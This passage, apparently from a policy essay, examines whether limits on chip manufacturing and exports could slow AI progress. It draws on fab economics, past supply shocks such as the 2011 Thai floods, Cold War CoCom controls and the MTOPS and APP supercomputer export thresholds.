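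The general mechanism is more believable than the dates. If extra compute speeds up research, a growing stock of chips makes it easier to break a pause quickly. Stopping chip production as well would remove this advantage, since the follower would have no more compute in the third year than in the first. But the time needed to catch up could still shrink if its researchers kept finding better algorithms through small experiments.

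## What chip factories cost, and what shortages have done to progress

A single chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars. Factories that expensive are hard to hide and slow to replace, which makes chip-making easier to restrict. But their owners also need enormous sales to pay for each improvement. A limit on either AI chips or the chips in products like phones and game consoles could therefore slow improvements in both.

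### Why chips get cheaper

A chip factory, or fab, prints patterns of transistors, the tiny switches that do a computer's work, onto silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into chips. If engineers make the transistors smaller, more of them fit on a wafer, and each transistor costs less unless the wafer becomes much more expensive to process. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. His original 1965 version was about the number of transistors per chip that gave the lowest cost per transistor.

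Manufacturers also learn from volume. When a fab starts using a new process, many of its chips are faulty, and the share that work rises as engineers find the causes. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a 2013 study that found this kind of learning in about 60 technologies. Gwern also describes one of the first electronic computers, built in the 1940s, in which more than half the vacuum tubes were a cheap mass-market type. Its builders had learned that the tubes made in the largest numbers were often more reliable than expensive ones sold for their long life.

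Large sales also spread fixed costs. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* reports an estimate by the consultancy IBS that a fab processing 50,000 wafers a month with 2-nanometre technology, the most advanced now in mass production, would cost $28 billion. Over five years, such a fab can process three million wafers, which adds about $9,300 to the cost of each, or about $18,700 if customers order only half as many. Designing a complex chip for this process costs hundreds of millions of dollars more, which the seller has to recover however many chips it sells.

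However, smaller transistors are no longer reliably cheaper. Asterisk cites IBS figures in which the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and by 2023 was back at about its 2005 level. Computing for AI still kept getting cheaper, partly because engineers designed chips specifically for the arithmetic of AI. Google's third-generation AI chip was two to four times as fast as Nvidia's V100, even though Google used an older manufacturing process. If a government froze manufacturing technology but not chip design, AI chips would therefore keep improving for some time.

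### What each improvement costs

The most expensive machines in a leading fab print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The newest, High-NA EUV machines, can cost $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. IBS attributes most of the $8 billion cost difference between a 2-nanometre fab and a 3-nanometre one to older EUV machines. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, puts the usual cost of a leading fab at $20 billion, but the cost of Terafab, a giant plant that Elon Musk plans to build in Texas, at $55 billion or more.

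Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that the cost of chip-making tools doubles every four years. People often apply it to whole fabs, but it has not fitted their costs very well. Gwern quotes a critic who pointed out in 2003 that a fab should by then have cost $10 billion, but actually cost about $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s. Costs then rose from $2 billion in 2004 to $28 billion for a fab that opens in 2025, doubling about every five and a half years before adjusting for inflation.

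The critic also noted that a more expensive fab can still make cheaper chips if it makes enough of them. Between the early 1990s and 2003, the number of wafers a fab could process in an hour more than doubled. In DIGITIMES's *ASML to deliver first High-NA chips within months despite cost concerns* (2026), ASML's chief executive makes a similar argument for High-NA machines, which cost more to buy but can print in one exposure a pattern that would otherwise take several. Rising fab costs therefore suggest that fewer companies can afford to take part, but they are poor evidence that progress is about to stop by itself.

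Research has also become more expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that the productivity of semiconductor research falls by about 6.8 percent a year (described in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas*, 2017).

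Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* carries an objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Chips had doubled in density about 25 times since the early 1970s, which made them some 32 million times as dense. One more doubling therefore adds vastly more transistors than the first did, and should be expected to take more people. The objection is fair, but the industry has still kept up its percentage growth only by hiring more and more researchers.

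The earlier equation for algorithmic progress can be used to estimate roughly how chips would improve if chip research stopped growing. If doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress, these figures imply that *b*, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is about 0.2 for chips. With a constant number of researchers, density would rise 14-fold in ten years instead of 32-fold, and 80-fold in twenty years instead of about 1,000-fold. If a government only froze research budgets, the policy would therefore take a long time to have much effect. To stall chips as dath ilan did, the government would have to stop most of the research.

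The calculation leaves out physical limits. Asterisk predicted in 2023 that transistors would stop shrinking within a decade, because very small ones switch on and off at random and light can't print features below a certain size. If so, a deliberate stall in miniaturization would matter less, though manufacturers could still stack transistors in layers or design more specialized chips.

### Who paid for the chips that AI uses

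Other customers, such as smartphone makers, paid for most of the technology in AI companies' early chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by others, manufactures nearly all the leading AI processors. In the third quarter of 2019, smartphones accounted for 49 percent of its revenue and high-performance computing, which includes AI, for 29 percent, according to its earnings call. In that quarter's results, TSMC (2019) expected strong demand for its new 7-nanometre process and listed high-end smartphones first among the reasons. Nvidia used that process for the A100, its main AI chip of 2020. Apple used the next process, 5-nanometre, for its phone chips about two years before Nvidia sold the H100, which uses a version of that process.

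Spending on AI chips could not have paid for this progress on its own. TSMC planned to spend $14 billion to $15 billion on fabs and equipment in 2019, while Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips came to about $3 billion in its financial year ending in January 2020. AI accelerators also developed from graphics chips, which had depended on demand for video games. If a government had stalled the phone, PC and games industries in 2010, AI developers would probably have had much slower chips in 2020, even if the law had never mentioned AI.

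AI demand has since grown enough to support the industry. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing made up 68 percent of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21 percent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC's dollar revenue from phones has roughly doubled since 2019, while its dollar revenue from high-performance computing has grown about twelvefold. High-performance computing includes more than AI, so these figures somewhat overstate AI's share.

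The money comes mainly from a few very large companies, which are investing in data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that, as of October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Some of this pays for buildings, power equipment and warehouses that have little to do with AI. TSMC expects to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about four times its 2019 budget, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's October call with investors.

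A limit on ordinary computing would therefore have a very different effect now, and might even speed up AI in the short run. If people could no longer buy new phones, TSMC would lose about a fifth of its revenue, but AI companies would probably buy the spare capacity.

Makers of phones and laptops also depend on AI companies, which now help pay for chip-making processes that the device makers will use. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) expects chip-makers to be affected quickly if the biggest buyers slow their spending, whether because financing becomes expensive or because AI laboratories slow their work.

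The spending could also fall without any new law. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX each spent more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). If investors lose patience, the supply of hardware may grow more slowly for a few years, and people could easily mistake that slowdown for the effect of a restriction in force at the time.

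### Gwern's case for controlling the factories

Gwern wrote most of his case for regulating fabs in 2012, before AI companies bought chips on this scale. He learned only after writing the essay that the computer scientist Anthony Berglas had already proposed a moratorium on faster computers. Berglas argued that although a small team of clever programmers could work anywhere, nobody could build advanced chips in a garage. He later stopped believing that restricting hardware could prevent AGI.

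In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern counts fewer than 14 companies behind most of the world's chip production. Fewer manufacturers can make each new generation of chips. About 20 could make them at 130 nanometres, but only five at 20 to 22. He thinks the industry stays concentrated because small fabs cannot spread their costs over enough chips. If regulation drove production into small or hidden fabs, chips would cost more and improve more slowly, as the regulators intended.

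Fabs are also conspicuous. One that Gwern describes used 55 to 65 megawatts, and a large one needs dozens of miles of pipes for purified water. For one new fab, Intel excavated 875,000 cubic yards of earth and brought in a crane that took about 250 truckloads to deliver. Criminals can make drugs in small laboratories with century-old chemistry, but nobody has made advanced processors that way. Gwern compares fabs with nuclear weapons, which far fewer countries acquired than people expected in the 1940s. New nuclear states also tended to build relatively crude bombs, so he suggests that governments can control the most advanced version of a technology more easily than old, simple ones.

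The comparison with nuclear weapons supports only part of the case that a hardware limit could work. Governments have strong reasons to keep nuclear weapons from their rivals and can do without more of them, but almost every business and household uses chips. Simple versions of the technology also matter more in computing. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, an AGI needs only about the speed of one H100, so chip factories several generations behind could still make enough hardware to run an AGI. Gwern's argument applies better to brain emulation, which may need far more computing power.

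Gwern thinks only governments could control chip factories, and he doubts they would agree to do so. He thinks China is very unlikely to accept such a plan, because its government depends on economic growth and distrusts international agreements that would hold it back. He is nearly certain that no country will attack chip factories to delay AGI. The United States declined to attack the Soviet nuclear programme when the danger was much clearer.

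He also acknowledges that limiting chips would cause economic harm. It would keep the price of computing from falling below a certain level, which would especially hurt the developing world and makers of cheap devices with small built-in processors. He writes that "any delay in economic growth also kills" and says he will not try to show that the benefits outweigh this. His essay therefore argues that states could slow chip progress without arguing that they should.

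### What accidental shortages did

Gwern uses accidents to test how easily chip-making can be disrupted. The test is useful, but an idle fab loses output without necessarily losing technical knowledge. To delay better chips, an accident also has to hold up research or the building of new fabs.

In 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba flash-memory fab dropped for less than a tenth of a second, and analysts estimated that this cut the world's output of such chips by 7.5 percent for the quarter. A 13-minute power failure in 2019 cut a quarter's output by about 16 percent. These cases are better evidence that production is fragile than that progress is, though Gwern concludes the latter. Toshiba's engineers still knew how to make the chips, and after the 2010 failure the fab was running normally again in two days.

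On 4 July 1993, an explosion and fire wrecked a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, which made at least 60 percent of the world's supply of a resin for packaging memory chips. Speculators rushed to buy DRAM, the main working memory in computers, and within about four weeks the average open-market price rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte. Large computer companies with long-term contracts suffered much less than small ones.

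Gwern points to a graph in which memory prices stop falling in 1993 and stay roughly level until about 1997. The fire probably caused only a little of this delay. An industry analyst he quotes says that a shortage was already developing, that other factors kept it going until the end of 1995, and that the industry found plenty of alternatives to the resin within a week. Manufacturers still moved from 4-megabit to 16-megabit memory chips during those years, so technical progress slowed little, if at all.

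The strongest evidence that a shortage can cause a lasting setback comes from hard disks, whose industry is similarly concentrated to chipmaking. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit the centre of an area with about a quarter of the world's disk-making capacity. Manufacturers restarted one flooded plant in December and others in March 2012, and output recovered by September. Before the floods, the price of a given amount of storage halved about every year. Gwern bought a 1.5-terabyte disk for $51 in March 2011, but a year later a similar disk cost about $100.

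If research had continued during the floods, prices might have fallen unusually fast afterwards as manufacturers used the accumulated improvements. Gwern saw no sign of this by August 2012, so he predicted only that the old rate of decline would resume from the new, higher price. Even that was far too optimistic, as storage per dollar shows.

| Date | Gwern's forecast, gigabytes per dollar | Actual |
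|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23.3 |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 33 |

His disk from before the floods had given him 29 gigabytes per dollar, so after three and a half years buyers got about an eighth more storage for their money. Backblaze, which stores customers' backups on many thousands of disks, paid about 4 cents per gigabyte just before the floods and up to 6 cents afterwards, and did not get back to 4 cents until September 2013. Its cost per gigabyte had fallen 45 percent between January 2009 and January 2011, but fell only 26 percent between January 2015 and January 2017.

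The floods explain the first two years of high prices well, but other causes better explain the slow progress that followed, which would probably have happened anyway. Mergers left only three manufacturers, which had less reason to undercut each other. The floods did not cause the largest mergers, which were agreed months earlier. People were also buying tablets instead of desktop computers, and solid-state drives were replacing hard disks in laptops. Engineers were approaching the limits of their recording method, and its planned successor, which heats the disk with a laser, arrived many years late.

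Even so, the disk industry weakens the argument that progress catches up after a pause. Nobody lost the research, and demand for storage kept growing, yet prices never returned to their earlier path. This fits the earlier comparison with other technologies, in which AI Impacts found no clear example of progress catching up. The disk industry is weaker evidence about AI algorithms, which developers can copy without building a factory.

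The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 came from demand more than from lost production. Carmakers cancelled orders early in the pandemic, while people stuck at home bought more computers. When the carmakers returned, fabs had no spare capacity, and the carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than planned. Game consoles and graphics cards were also hard to find. Yet the industry sold a record number of chips in 2021, and many of the scarcest ones were simple parts made with old processes.

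The chip technology used for AI kept improving during the shortage. TSMC began mass production with its 5-nanometre process in 2020 and its 3-nanometre process at the end of 2022, and Nvidia released the A100 and the H100. The shortage held up car production for two years but does not seem to have delayed leading chips by much, though some might have arrived a little sooner without it.

### A shortage that AI caused

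In the current memory shortage, AI companies are outbidding everyone else. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips. Manufacturers earn much more from it than from memory for phones and PCs, so they have shifted production towards it. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $200 billion, while shipments rose only about 4 percent. The average price was therefore about four and a half times what it had been a year earlier.

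Forecasts for phone shipments in 2026 got worse throughout the year. In January, the research firm Counterpoint expected a fall of 2.1 percent, according to Eastern Eye's *Smartphones and PCs may get up to 20 per cent more expensive*. By June, another firm, Gartner, expected a fall of 8.4 percent. In November, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) put the decline in shipments of phones' main processors, rather than phones themselves, at nearly a fifth.

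The memory shortage affects buyers of cheap devices most. Memory makes up 43 percent of the parts cost of a phone that sells for under $200, according to The Indian Express' *More expensive phones, PCs*, and Counterpoint expected such phones to cost about $30 more. Some manufacturers are cutting production of their cheapest models. According to Kundu's *PC and smartphone prices could jump as much as 8%*, Apple and Samsung had already secured enough memory for 18 to 24 months, while budget brands had smaller profit margins to absorb the increase. Li's *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* (2026) likewise finds that mass-market sales have suffered most.

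AI companies have kept expanding through the shortages, increasing their investment by 84 percent in a year when the supply of memory hardly grew. They also face shortages of their own. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. But the cut was only about 3 percent of the plan.

If a cap limits the total output of fabs but manufacturers can still sell to whoever pays most, phones and laptops will become scarce long before AI chips do. To slow AI, the cap would have to be extremely tight or come with a limit on how many of the chips may go to AI.

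No accident closely resembles a deliberate limit, however. After a fire or flood, manufacturers try to restore production, and high prices help pay for new fabs. A legal cap would prevent them from building those fabs even if buyers were desperate. If the cap lasted long enough, engineers might leave the industry and suppliers might close, which has not happened in any of these shortages. A long, well-enforced limit may therefore slow chip technology more than accidents suggest.

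### What slower computing would cost

Growth accounting, which divides economic growth among its sources, gives a rough idea of the economic cost of stalling progress in chips. For information technology, economists add up the gains from businesses using more and better computers and the gains from making computers more efficiently. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that information technology added about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in US output per hour between 1995 and 2004, about half of that growth. Between 2004 and 2012, it added only about 0.6 points a year.

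These figures include software and communications equipment, which could keep improving on old chips. Suppose a complete stall in general-purpose chips removes half of the more recent contribution, or 0.3 percentage points a year. After ten years, output would be about 3 percent lower than it would have been. For an economy the size of America's, which produces about $30 trillion a year, the loss would be $900 billion in the tenth year and roughly $5 trillion over the decade. If the stall removed the entire contribution, both losses would double.

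The share of one half is a guess, and the true cost could lie well outside this range. Official statistics may have understated how quickly chips improved after 2004, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out anything AI might add to growth, since the policy's purpose is to delay advanced AI. Businesses would offset some of the cost by writing more efficient software, which they had little reason to do while computers kept getting faster.

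The cost would start small and grow, and after a three-year stall output would be about 1 percent lower, or $270 billion a year. The loss would end if chips then caught up with their old path. But if they only resumed their old rate of progress, as Gwern wrongly expected disks to do, output would stay about 1 percent lower for as long as the gap lasted.

Who is harmed depends on the kind of limit. If chips stop improving but fabs can make as many as people want, a cheap phone stays as good and as affordable as it is now, and may get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Everyone misses out on future improvements, and the people who lose most may be those who cannot yet afford a computer but soon could have. A cap on output raises prices immediately, and the memory shortage suggests that poorer buyers would be the first to go without.

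Shareholders would lose too, including many people with pensions, because a few technology companies make up a large part of the stock market. Owners of existing chips might gain, since their machines would take longer to become obsolete. A limit on AI accelerators alone would spare phone and laptop buyers most of these costs and might make memory cheaper. But in the long run it would remove the customers who now pay for much of the progress in ordinary chips.

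## Export limits on ordinary computers since the Cold War

From 1949 to 1994, Western governments coordinated limits on who could buy ordinary computers through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which tried to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. CoCom is the closest precedent for restricting general-purpose hardware, although it never tried to slow the improvement of computers in the West.

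### What CoCom restricted

CoCom's members met in Paris and kept a common list of restricted goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others, and any of them could object. But CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the list under its own laws. The early bans ranged from needles to anchors, according to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, and over the following decades members narrowed them to advanced technology. They added computers to the list in 1958. They also restricted equipment for making chips, because a country that had it would no longer need to import chips.

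CoCom never stopped all computer sales. A British Elliott 802 went to the Soviet Union in 1959, and in the 1970s the American company Control Data sold large machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries. Time magazine reported that Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, bought two American computers in 1975 for about $5 million each. Governments usually approved slower machines and refused faster ones. For the most powerful machines, they could require round-the-clock surveillance or software that recorded what the buyer ran. The limits also changed with politics. The United States cancelled several sales after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but let Britain export its slower computers so that Britain would stay committed to CoCom.

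*Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that export controls on all kinds of goods cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year.

### How far behind the Soviet Union fell

Soviet engineers started only slightly behind the leaders in computing. Their first electronic computer that could store its own program, the MESM, ran in 1951, two years after the first British one. Dates in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) and in Goodman's later work show that the gap then widened.

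| Step | In the West | In the Soviet bloc | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | 1949 | 1951 | 2 years |
| Large computer built from transistors | 1958 | 1964 | 6 years |
| Integrated circuits in larger commercial computers | 1965 | 1972–73 | 7–8 years |
| IBM's System/360 family and its Soviet-bloc copy | 1965 | 1972–73 | 7–8 years |
| IBM's System/370 family and its copy | 1970 | 1979–82 (forecast) | 9–12 years |

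Among the most powerful computers, the lag was at least as long. The American Cray-1 of 1976 had a peak speed of 160 million operations per second. The Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, the most powerful computer that Soviet factories produced in series, reached 94 million with ten processors.

The Soviet Union also made far fewer computers. IBM built more than 14,000 machines of one transistorized series between 1960 and 1963. Soviet factories took about 15 years to make perhaps 3,000 of the M-20, an important military and industrial computer, and its transistorized successor.

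In 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to catch up by copying. With its Eastern European allies it developed a family of computers called Ryad, which used the same instructions as IBM's System/360 but did not reproduce its circuits part by part. The aim was to run IBM's software, on which IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of working years. Goodman thought the West had no effective way to withhold this software, because thousands of IBM customers had it and several Soviet allies had legally bought System/360 machines. Even so, copying the System/360 took about as long as IBM had needed to develop it.

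In the history thesis *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) considers the 1967 decision a disaster for Soviet computing because it moved money and talent away from original Soviet designs. It came within months of an American decision to let Eastern Europe buy production lines for slow computers. If this account is right, looser export controls held the Soviet Union back more than stricter ones would have, because Soviet engineers stopped trying to develop their own designs.

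Soviet agents also bought restricted machines through front companies. In 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized American VAX computers that smugglers were sending to the Soviet Union. In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, CoCom unintentionally taught the Soviets to excel at smuggling and reverse-engineering computers.

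Smugglers had less success with the fastest machines. In *Building on the Basics*, a study for the American government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) found few cases in which hostile countries had secretly obtained Western supercomputers during the Cold War. A supercomputer filled a room, needed the manufacturer's engineers, and was one of a few dozen in the world, so someone would notice if it went missing.

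### How much of the lag the controls caused

The Soviet system probably caused most of the lag in ordinary computers. Planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many processors it made, and gave it little reason to supply printers, disk drives, software or repairs. Customers had to maintain the machines themselves, and often altered them so much that they could no longer share programs. By the late 1970s the country was making more computers than it could support. The government also restricted foreign travel by its own specialists, which stopped them from learning things that export rules did not restrict.

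Goodman judged that the Soviet military could have had better computers in the early 1960s if it had pressed for them, but that it had other priorities. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from AFSA, the association of American diplomats, quotes a 1969 CIA assessment that the Soviet way of working delayed imported technology and made it less effective. In a 1975 survey, 85 percent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand. Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers years earlier, but many stood unused.

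British, French and West German computer makers faced no embargo, but most of them also fell behind IBM. Part of the Soviet lag therefore reflects the unusual strength of the American industry. However, Western European buyers such as French banks could buy IBM computers, while Soviet buyers usually had to wait for copies.

Other evidence suggests that the controls mattered. Soviet diplomats worked hard to weaken them, which suggests they had some effect. The Soviet Union also stayed far behind in supercomputers, where the controls were tightest. A planned economy should have had an advantage there, since a state can order a few expensive machines without a consumer market. Cappiello concludes that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap. None of these accounts estimates how many years either cause added. CoCom may have added several years to the lag in the fastest machines,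 but there is little reason to think it caused most of the ten-year lag in ordinary ones.

### The American speed limits of the 1990s

Personal computers made the old system unworkable because manufacturers in many countries were selling millions of them through countless dealers. In January 1985, the United States stopped controlling early models such as the IBM PC-XT. It kept its controls on supercomputers, so officials had to define what counted as one. The United States had begun coordinating those controls in 1984 with Japan, the only other major producer of supercomputers.

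Export limits were first based on a list of named machines, and later on speed measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. To calculate this speed, an engineer multiplies the highest rate at which each part of the computer could perform operations by 1/3 + *w*/96, where *w* is the number of bits in each operation. A 64-bit operation therefore counts in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. The engineer then combines the results for all the processors, with a discount for the difficulty of making them work together. The measure describes what the hardware could do in theory, regardless of the program it runs.

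After CoCom ended in 1994, its members and other countries, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments tell each other about sensitive sales but cannot veto them. The United States continued to set its own limits, and from 1996 it sorted countries into tiers, with Russia, China, India and Pakistan among those in the third. The table gives the speeds above which exporters needed a licence, as recorded in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The first two figures are the general definition of a supercomputer, and the others apply to civilian buyers in the third tier.

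| Date of the decision | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the 1992 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 1 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 63 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 103 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

The limit doubled about once a year, twice as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. Officials had to raise it that quickly because processors were getting faster and manufacturers were putting more of them in each machine. In February 1993, when President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company was already building desktop workstations that exceeded it. The 2002 increase reportedly followed Intel's new Itanium processor. One Itanium ran at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them reached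 the new limit of 190,000. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that officially defined a supercomputer twelve years earlier.

Apple's Power Mac G4 was the most famous computer affected by these limits. When Apple launched it in August 1999, it exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, the level at which a 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling to a third-tier country. Apple publicized this with a television advertisement that showed the computer surrounded by tanks. Clinton had announced a higher level of 6,500 MTOPS in July, but the law imposed a six-month wait, so an ordinary desktop computer counted as a sensitive export until early 2000.

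Japan had a similar problem with the PlayStation 2. In April 2000, a month after Sony began selling the console, the Japanese government required permission to export it in quantity, because its graphics hardware was fast enough in principle to help guide a missile. Sony launched it in America that October and eventually sold more than 150 million worldwide. In 2003 researchers at the University of Illinois linked about 70 of them into a small scientific supercomputer, and in 2010 the US Air Force built a much larger one from over 1,700 PlayStation 3s. Both projects were legal, but a hostile government could have bought the same consoles in shops.

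Officials struggled to enforce even the limits that still applied. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences, and the United States negotiated for two years before Russia moved them to a civilian centre nearby. A Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun computer to a Chinese military institute. By January 2002 American inspectors were about 700 visits behind schedule, partly because the law required them to check computers that were no longer fast enough to matter.

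### The measure that replaced MTOPS

By 2001 three expert reports had urged the government to abandon MTOPS. They pointed out that it ignored the speed of a computer's memory and the connections between its processors, and that it made little sense for groups of linked machines. In December 2005 the Wassenaar countries adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), and the United States followed in April 2006. The formula is

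APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + …

where *R* is the number of 64-bit arithmetic operations that a processor can perform each second, in trillions. The weight *W* is 0.9 for vector processors, the kind in traditional supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The lower weight gave ordinary processors more room. The American limit for third-tier countries began at 0.75.

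Faster chips overtook this number as well. An H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so even with the lower weight, one chip scores about 10. APP is also a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for AI. Weapons designers need 64-bit precision for simulations, but AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer, and at that precision an H100 is about 30 times as fast. A chip with most of its 64-bit circuits removed would have a very low APP but be just as useful for AI. The AI chip rules in force since 2022 count low-precision operations instead.

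### Whether a limit can be enforced

Goodman and colleagues tried to set the limit with a test instead of bargaining. Under their test, a limit makes sense only if some dangerous uses need fast computers, hostile countries could carry out those uses, and governments can control the computers. The first and last conditions each set a bound on where the limit can go.

The lower bound is the speed of the best computer that a determined buyer can get anyway, either from a market too large to police or from the buyer's own industry. A limit below this speed burdens honest sellers and stops hardly anyone else. The upper bound is the lowest speed that the dangerous uses require, since a higher limit would permit machines that the rule should stop. In mid-1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. It found a group of military research uses that began at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group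 of battlefield uses, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000.

That left room for a limit only temporarily, because the study expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 MTOPS by 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000, above the starting point of both groups. The government nevertheless set the 1996 limit for military buyers in the third tier at 2,000 MTOPS, less than half the level the study had just called enforceable. Officials later justified each increase in the limit by saying that computers had become "widely available" or "uncontrollable", but the GAO, Congress's auditor, complained in *Export Controls* that no law or regulation defined either term.

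According to the study, small computers are harder to control because they are easier to move, and cheap ones because they have more buyers and the dealers who sell them may not know where they end up. Companies told the researchers that they would lose track of a model somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. Because old machines are resold, the researchers assumed that governments would lose control of a model about two years after its release. Upgrades also make control harder, because a customer could legally buy a small server and add processors later without telling anyone. In 1994, a Silicon Graphics server cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18.

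Buyers can also build their own computers when they cannot import them. India bought an American Cray supercomputer in 1986 for weather forecasting, on conditions that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers were annoyed by the price and the restrictions. Although India had no advanced chip industry, they built a machine called Param by linking 64 commercially available Western chips. It reached 1.5 billion operations per second in about 1992, roughly nine times the peak speed of a Cray-1.

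Goodman and colleagues were more doubtful about ordinary workstations that buyers networked together. These clusters worked well on jobs that split into independent pieces, but their connections were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer. On many harder problems, adding machines beyond 8 to 12 helped little. The study therefore left clusters largely out of its lower bound. Within a decade, faster networks had made clusters a standard way to build supercomputers, which raised the true lower bound well above the official one.

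By this test, nobody could reliably control individual AI accelerators once they are on the open market. They are small, they cost tens of thousands of dollars rather than millions, and companies have bought millions of them. A cluster that can train a leading model is much more like an old supercomputer, since it fills a building and draws as much power as a town. Controls on training are therefore more likely to work than controls on running a finished model.

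The test also gives a reason to expect a worldwide limit to last longer than CoCom's successors did. The American thresholds became obsolete mainly because uncontrolled computers kept improving. If every country stopped making faster chips, the lower bound would rise much more slowly, since buyers could raise it only by linking more of the existing chips. But the upper bound would keep falling as algorithms improved. In 1995 the study reported only a slow decline for military software, but at the rates estimated for AI, the two bounds could still meet within a few years.

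The Soviet lag of about ten years measures how far the Soviet Union trailed a West that kept advancing, not how long a worldwide limit would delay hardware. The first machine of each kind still appeared on time in the West. Soviet engineers could also copy Western work. They knew which designs worked, could study the machines, and could run software that Americans had already written. Under a worldwide limit, no country would have a leader to copy, so CoCom's record may understate how much such a limit, which no country has ever tried, would slow hardware.

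## Whether chip-making can be kept in few hands

If every advanced chip depends on equipment from a handful of companies, governments could limit the supply of advanced chips worldwide by controlling what those companies sell, but only until someone else learned to make equivalent equipment. American, Dutch and Japanese rules already keep the most advanced chip-making equipment out of China, so China's progress is the best available test of how far a determined state can get without it. The Soviet Union was in a similar position when it had to develop its computers without the West's best machines.

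### The steps in making an AI chip

Engineers first design the chip with specialized software. A fab then builds it in dozens of layers on a wafer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto it. Other tools etch away material along the pattern, deposit new material and measure the result. Finally, a packaging plant mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

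| Step | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, about three quarters of sales | Small suppliers such as Empyrean |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | A prototype that has made no chips |
| Immersion lithography, the older method | ASML, 98.7%; Nikon, 1.3% | About five machines planned for 2026 |
| Other tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Over 40% of China's own purchases in etching and deposition |
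| Contract manufacturing | TSMC, about 70% | SMIC, about 5% |
| HBM | SK Hynix, over half; Samsung and Micron, nearly all the rest | Low output |
| Packaging of leading AI chips | TSMC, most of it | Large packaging firms with less experience of AI chips |

The figures for software, manufacturing and HBM are market researchers' estimates from 2024 and 2025. The immersion shares are 2024 estimates by the research firm TechInsights.

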